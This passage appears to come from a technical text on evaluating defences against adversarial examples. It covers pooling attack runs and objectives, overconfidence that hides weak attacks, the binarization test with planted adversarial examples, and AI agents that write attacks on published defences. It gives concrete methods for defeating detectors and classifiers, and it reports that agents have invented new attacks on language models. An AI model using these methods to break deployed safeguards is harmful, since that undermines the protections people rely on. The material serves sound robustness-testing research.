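One good run on the adversarially trained network finds nearly everything that the other 83 find, but the best run on the confidence-calibrated network finds only about 60% as much error as all 84 runs combined. That run started from the clean image, so a tester who used only random starts might have missed it. Attacks on the calibrated network also needed up to 1,000 steps per run, while 200 were enough on the adversarially trained one.

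Stutz and colleagues conclude that the calibrated network is harder to attack, but the large gap between the best run and the pool could also mean that the search is incomplete. A tester can check by plotting the pooled error against the number of runs. If the curve is still rising, more runs would find more mistakes. A flat curve is less conclusive, because all the runs may share a weakness. These runs did share one, as Chen and colleagues later found many more accepted mistakes on networks of this kind by targeting each wrong class in turn.

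### Several objectives at once

Pooling helps most when the attacks differ in what they try to achieve. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) built a test on this idea and called it multi-armed evaluation. They attack each image with four different objectives and discard the results that don't fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for an image only if it flags every remaining attack.

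One objective is ordinary cross-entropy. Two others measure how far the output has moved from the clean output, using the KL divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance, which is

2 · arccos( Σᵢ √(pᵢ(x) · pᵢ(x′)) )

The fourth is a version of Gini impurity:

1 − √( Σᵢ pᵢ(x′)² )

This quantity is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.68 when ten classes are equally likely. Maximising it pushes the image towards where the network is most uncertain, whereas maximising cross-entropy tends to push it to where the network is confident in a wrong class.

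The table gives AUROCs for two detectors on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The attacks use PGD under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Each AUROC is an average over seven perturbation budgets.

| Detector | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher–Rao | Gini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.735 | 0.754 |
| KD+BU | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.509 |

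No single attack objective is hardest for every detector. A tester who attacked only with cross-entropy would rate feature squeezing far too highly. The LID detector has the opposite weakness, with an AUROC of 0.889 on Gini attacks and between 0.69 and 0.70 on attacks using the other three objectives.

The first three columns are almost identical because their objectives are nearly equivalent when the network is nearly certain of the true class on the clean image. In that case, the KL divergence reduces to −log p_y(x′), which is the cross-entropy, and the Fisher–Rao distance reduces to 2 · arccos(√p_y(x′)). Maximizing any of the three then means lowering the probability of the true class, so the test has closer to two distinct objectives than four.

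A tester should pool results across attack objectives rather than report only the lowest AUROC for a single objective. For example, KD+BU has an AUROC of at least 0.698 against each of the four objectives separately but close to chance against all four together, so attacks with different objectives must evade it on different images.

Feature squeezing seems to do slightly better against all four objectives together than against Gini alone, which a stricter pooled test should make impossible. Granese and colleagues explain that the two figures cover different images. The Gini column leaves out any image on which the Gini attack fails. The pooled test includes that image if another attack succeeds, and the image raises the score if the detector flags every successful attack on it. A tester can avoid this by using the same images in every column, so that the pooled AUROC cannot exceed the lowest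 AUROC for a single objective.

The pooled score also depends on how many attacks it includes. If a detector catches each kind of attack 90% of the time, independently of the others, it catches all of four attacks on 66% of images and all of thirteen on only 25%. The pooled score is suitable when the attacker knows the detector or can keep trying, but it is too strict for an attacker with one attempt and no knowledge of the detector, who cannot pick the version that will get through.

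Adding one unfamiliar attack can matter more than adding several similar ones. In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) tested NSS, a detector that looks for disturbances in the statistical regularities of natural photographs. Against twelve simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.960 at an L∞ budget of 0.0625 and 0.973 at 0.25. At 0.125, the test also included the Square attack, and the AUROC was 0.094. NSS was trained on PGD images, and the Square attack's random changes probably look quite different. A combination of four small detectors, with weights recalculated for each image, reached 0.889 in the same test.

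All of these attacks ignore the detector, so the multi-armed test cannot replace an adaptive attack. Some of its budgets are also very large. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any photograph into plain grey.

### Extreme confidence that looks like robustness

An attack can also fail because the network's outputs don't show which changes to the input are working. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Attacks on these classifiers swap words or letters and measure how the class probabilities change. The researchers divided a trained network's logits by a temperature T before the softmax. A small T makes the network extremely confident, and a large T makes it extremely unsure. Neither changes which class has the highest logit, so every predicted label stays the same.

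Suppose a two-class network favours the right class by 4 logits, and swapping one word reduces this lead to 3. At temperature T = 1, the probability of the right class falls from 0.982 to 0.953, so the attacker knows the swap helped. At T = 0.01, the leads become 400 and 300, and a computer rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. The attacker can no longer tell a useful swap from a useless one, although the same swaps would still change the label.

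The table shows results on film reviews under one word-swapping attack. In the last column, the attacker recalibrated a copy of the network by choosing a new temperature that made the copy's confidence match its accuracy. The attacker then searched for adversarial examples on the copy and used them on the original.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after recalibration |
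|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 20.4% | – |
| Same network, made overconfident | 89.0% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 88.2% | 26.7% | – |
| Adversarially trained, with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 64.5% | 25.2% |

The overconfident network seemed almost three times as robust as the ordinary one, but the whole gain disappeared after recalibration. The network in the last row is more worrying because it became overconfident as an unintended side effect of normalising the gradients during training. A tester could easily have taken the result as evidence of a better training method.

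Making the network extremely unsure had a smaller effect, raising accuracy under this attack from 20.4% to 25.2%. Ordinary recalibration did not remove the gain, but searching for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered accuracy to 20.9%. Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation include at least ordinary recalibration, which adjusts only one number.

Detectors on image classifiers may have benefited from the same effect. When Bahat and colleagues made their softmax about eight times as steep, their adaptive attack succeeded much less often. The change may have improved the detector, but it could also have hampered the attack. A tester could find out which by running the attack with a less steep softmax, then checking the resulting images against the detector with the steep one. Confidence-calibrated training could hamper attacks for the opposite reason,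 because nearly uniform outputs around an image also give an attacker little information about how to change it.

### Planting adversarial examples

An easy way to find a broken attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation. With an L∞ budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, including a clean image of another class that the system accepts. A sound attack should then succeed almost every time, so frequent failures suggest a fault in the attack. This check only catches gross errors, so many weak attacks still pass it.

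Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more demanding check called the binarization test. The tester alters the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the budget, then runs the original attack to see whether it finds one. For a clean image x, the steps are:

1. Sample random points well inside the ball around x, and others at a distance of exactly ε.
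2. Run all of them through the network and record the activity in its last hidden layer.
3. Replace the network's final layer with a new two-class layer, trained to put x and the inner points in one class and the outer points in the other.
4. Check that the new layer sorts all these points correctly. Every outer point is then an adversarial example for x.
5. Attack the altered network, starting from x.

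The test score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original layer's. Otherwise, the altered network could lose the very large or very small logits that made the original hard to attack.

A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the outer points are ones that the detector accepts, and the attack must find an accepted image with the other label. But the detector may reject hardly anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted version uses outer points that the detector flags, and the attack must find a flagged image with the other label. An attack must pass both versions, which is difficult unless it responds to the detector's score.

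Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of which later proved much weaker than reported. Eleven of the evaluations failed, including one for a detector by Yang and others that uses the classifier's earlier activity. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular version and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack, which also made the classifier's inner activity resemble that for an unattacked image, scored 0.99. It reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

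In another case, the original attack scored 0.04 because a bug let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. Fixing the bug and running more steps raised the score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the testers had aimed it away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistake on images that were already misclassified. The test could not reveal this error because the altered network classifies every starting image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images.

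Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. They then compare the attack with random guessing that uses about as many queries. If the attack does little better than guessing, its score is uninformative.

Failing the test can show that there is room for a stronger attack, even after one has succeeded. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack broke the honeypot detector but still fell short of the pass mark, so an even stronger attack may exist. However, failing does not prove that a defence is weak, and passing does not prove that the attack is strong enough for the original network.

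### AI agents as attackers

Designing an adaptive attack used to require an expert. The researchers who circumvented thirteen defences in 2020 concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each one needed careful tuning to its defence. Attacks still need that tuning, but AI agents can now do some of it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that the best way to attack most image defences was for a person to write and run some code. Agents built on language models can also write and run code.

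In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents attack image defences. They collected 51 implementations of published defences, written by the defences' designers or other researchers, and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It succeeds if its attack reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* added the last two rows of this table.

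| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 2020 conclusion no longer holds in general, since agents broke more than a third of the research implementations without a person designing the attack. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a lower bound on what newer agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also invented new attack methods for language models that outperform existing ones, and argues that testing a defence should include at least this kind of automated search.

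An agent's failure is still poor evidence that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps and recorded how many of the 51 research implementations Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each one:

- It got the defence to run on an image and return class probabilities for 31.
- It made the defence differentiable, so that an attack could use gradients, for 22.
- It carried out a working single-step attack on 13.
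- It extended this to a successful attack with many steps on 11.

Twenty-nine of the 40 failures came before the agent had any gradients to use. None of the models tested could attack any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. A defence can therefore look robust simply because its code is outdated.

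The agents may have seen published attacks on some of these defences during training. This probably did not inflate the early results much, because giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. A bigger limitation for testing detectors is that the success criterion measures only the loss of accuracy. Against a detector, the agent's goal should be to find misclassified inputs that the detector accepts when its false-positive rate is fixed.

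The early agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so designers can afford to run one before they publish. They should then check the agent's attack with planted adversarial examples, as they would check an attack of their own.

### What to report

A report on a detector should contain:

- The classifier's clean accuracy and robust accuracy without the detector.
- The rules for which clean and attacked images count, and how many there are of each.
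- The norm, budget, step size, number of steps and number of restarts for every attack, and whether it stops at the first success.
- The detection rate at a stated low false-positive rate, with the threshold set on separate clean images, along with the full ROC curve and the AUROC.
- The share of images for which at least one attack produces an accepted mistake, and the same figure for each attack alone.
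- An adaptive attack on the classifier and detector together, with an explanation of how it balances the two goals.
- Evidence that this attack works, including its results with an unlimited budget and on planted adversarial examples.
- The same tests on the plain confidence of an adversarially trained network.
- The share of clean images that an attacker can get rejected with a small perturbation.
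- Code and trained weights that run on current software.
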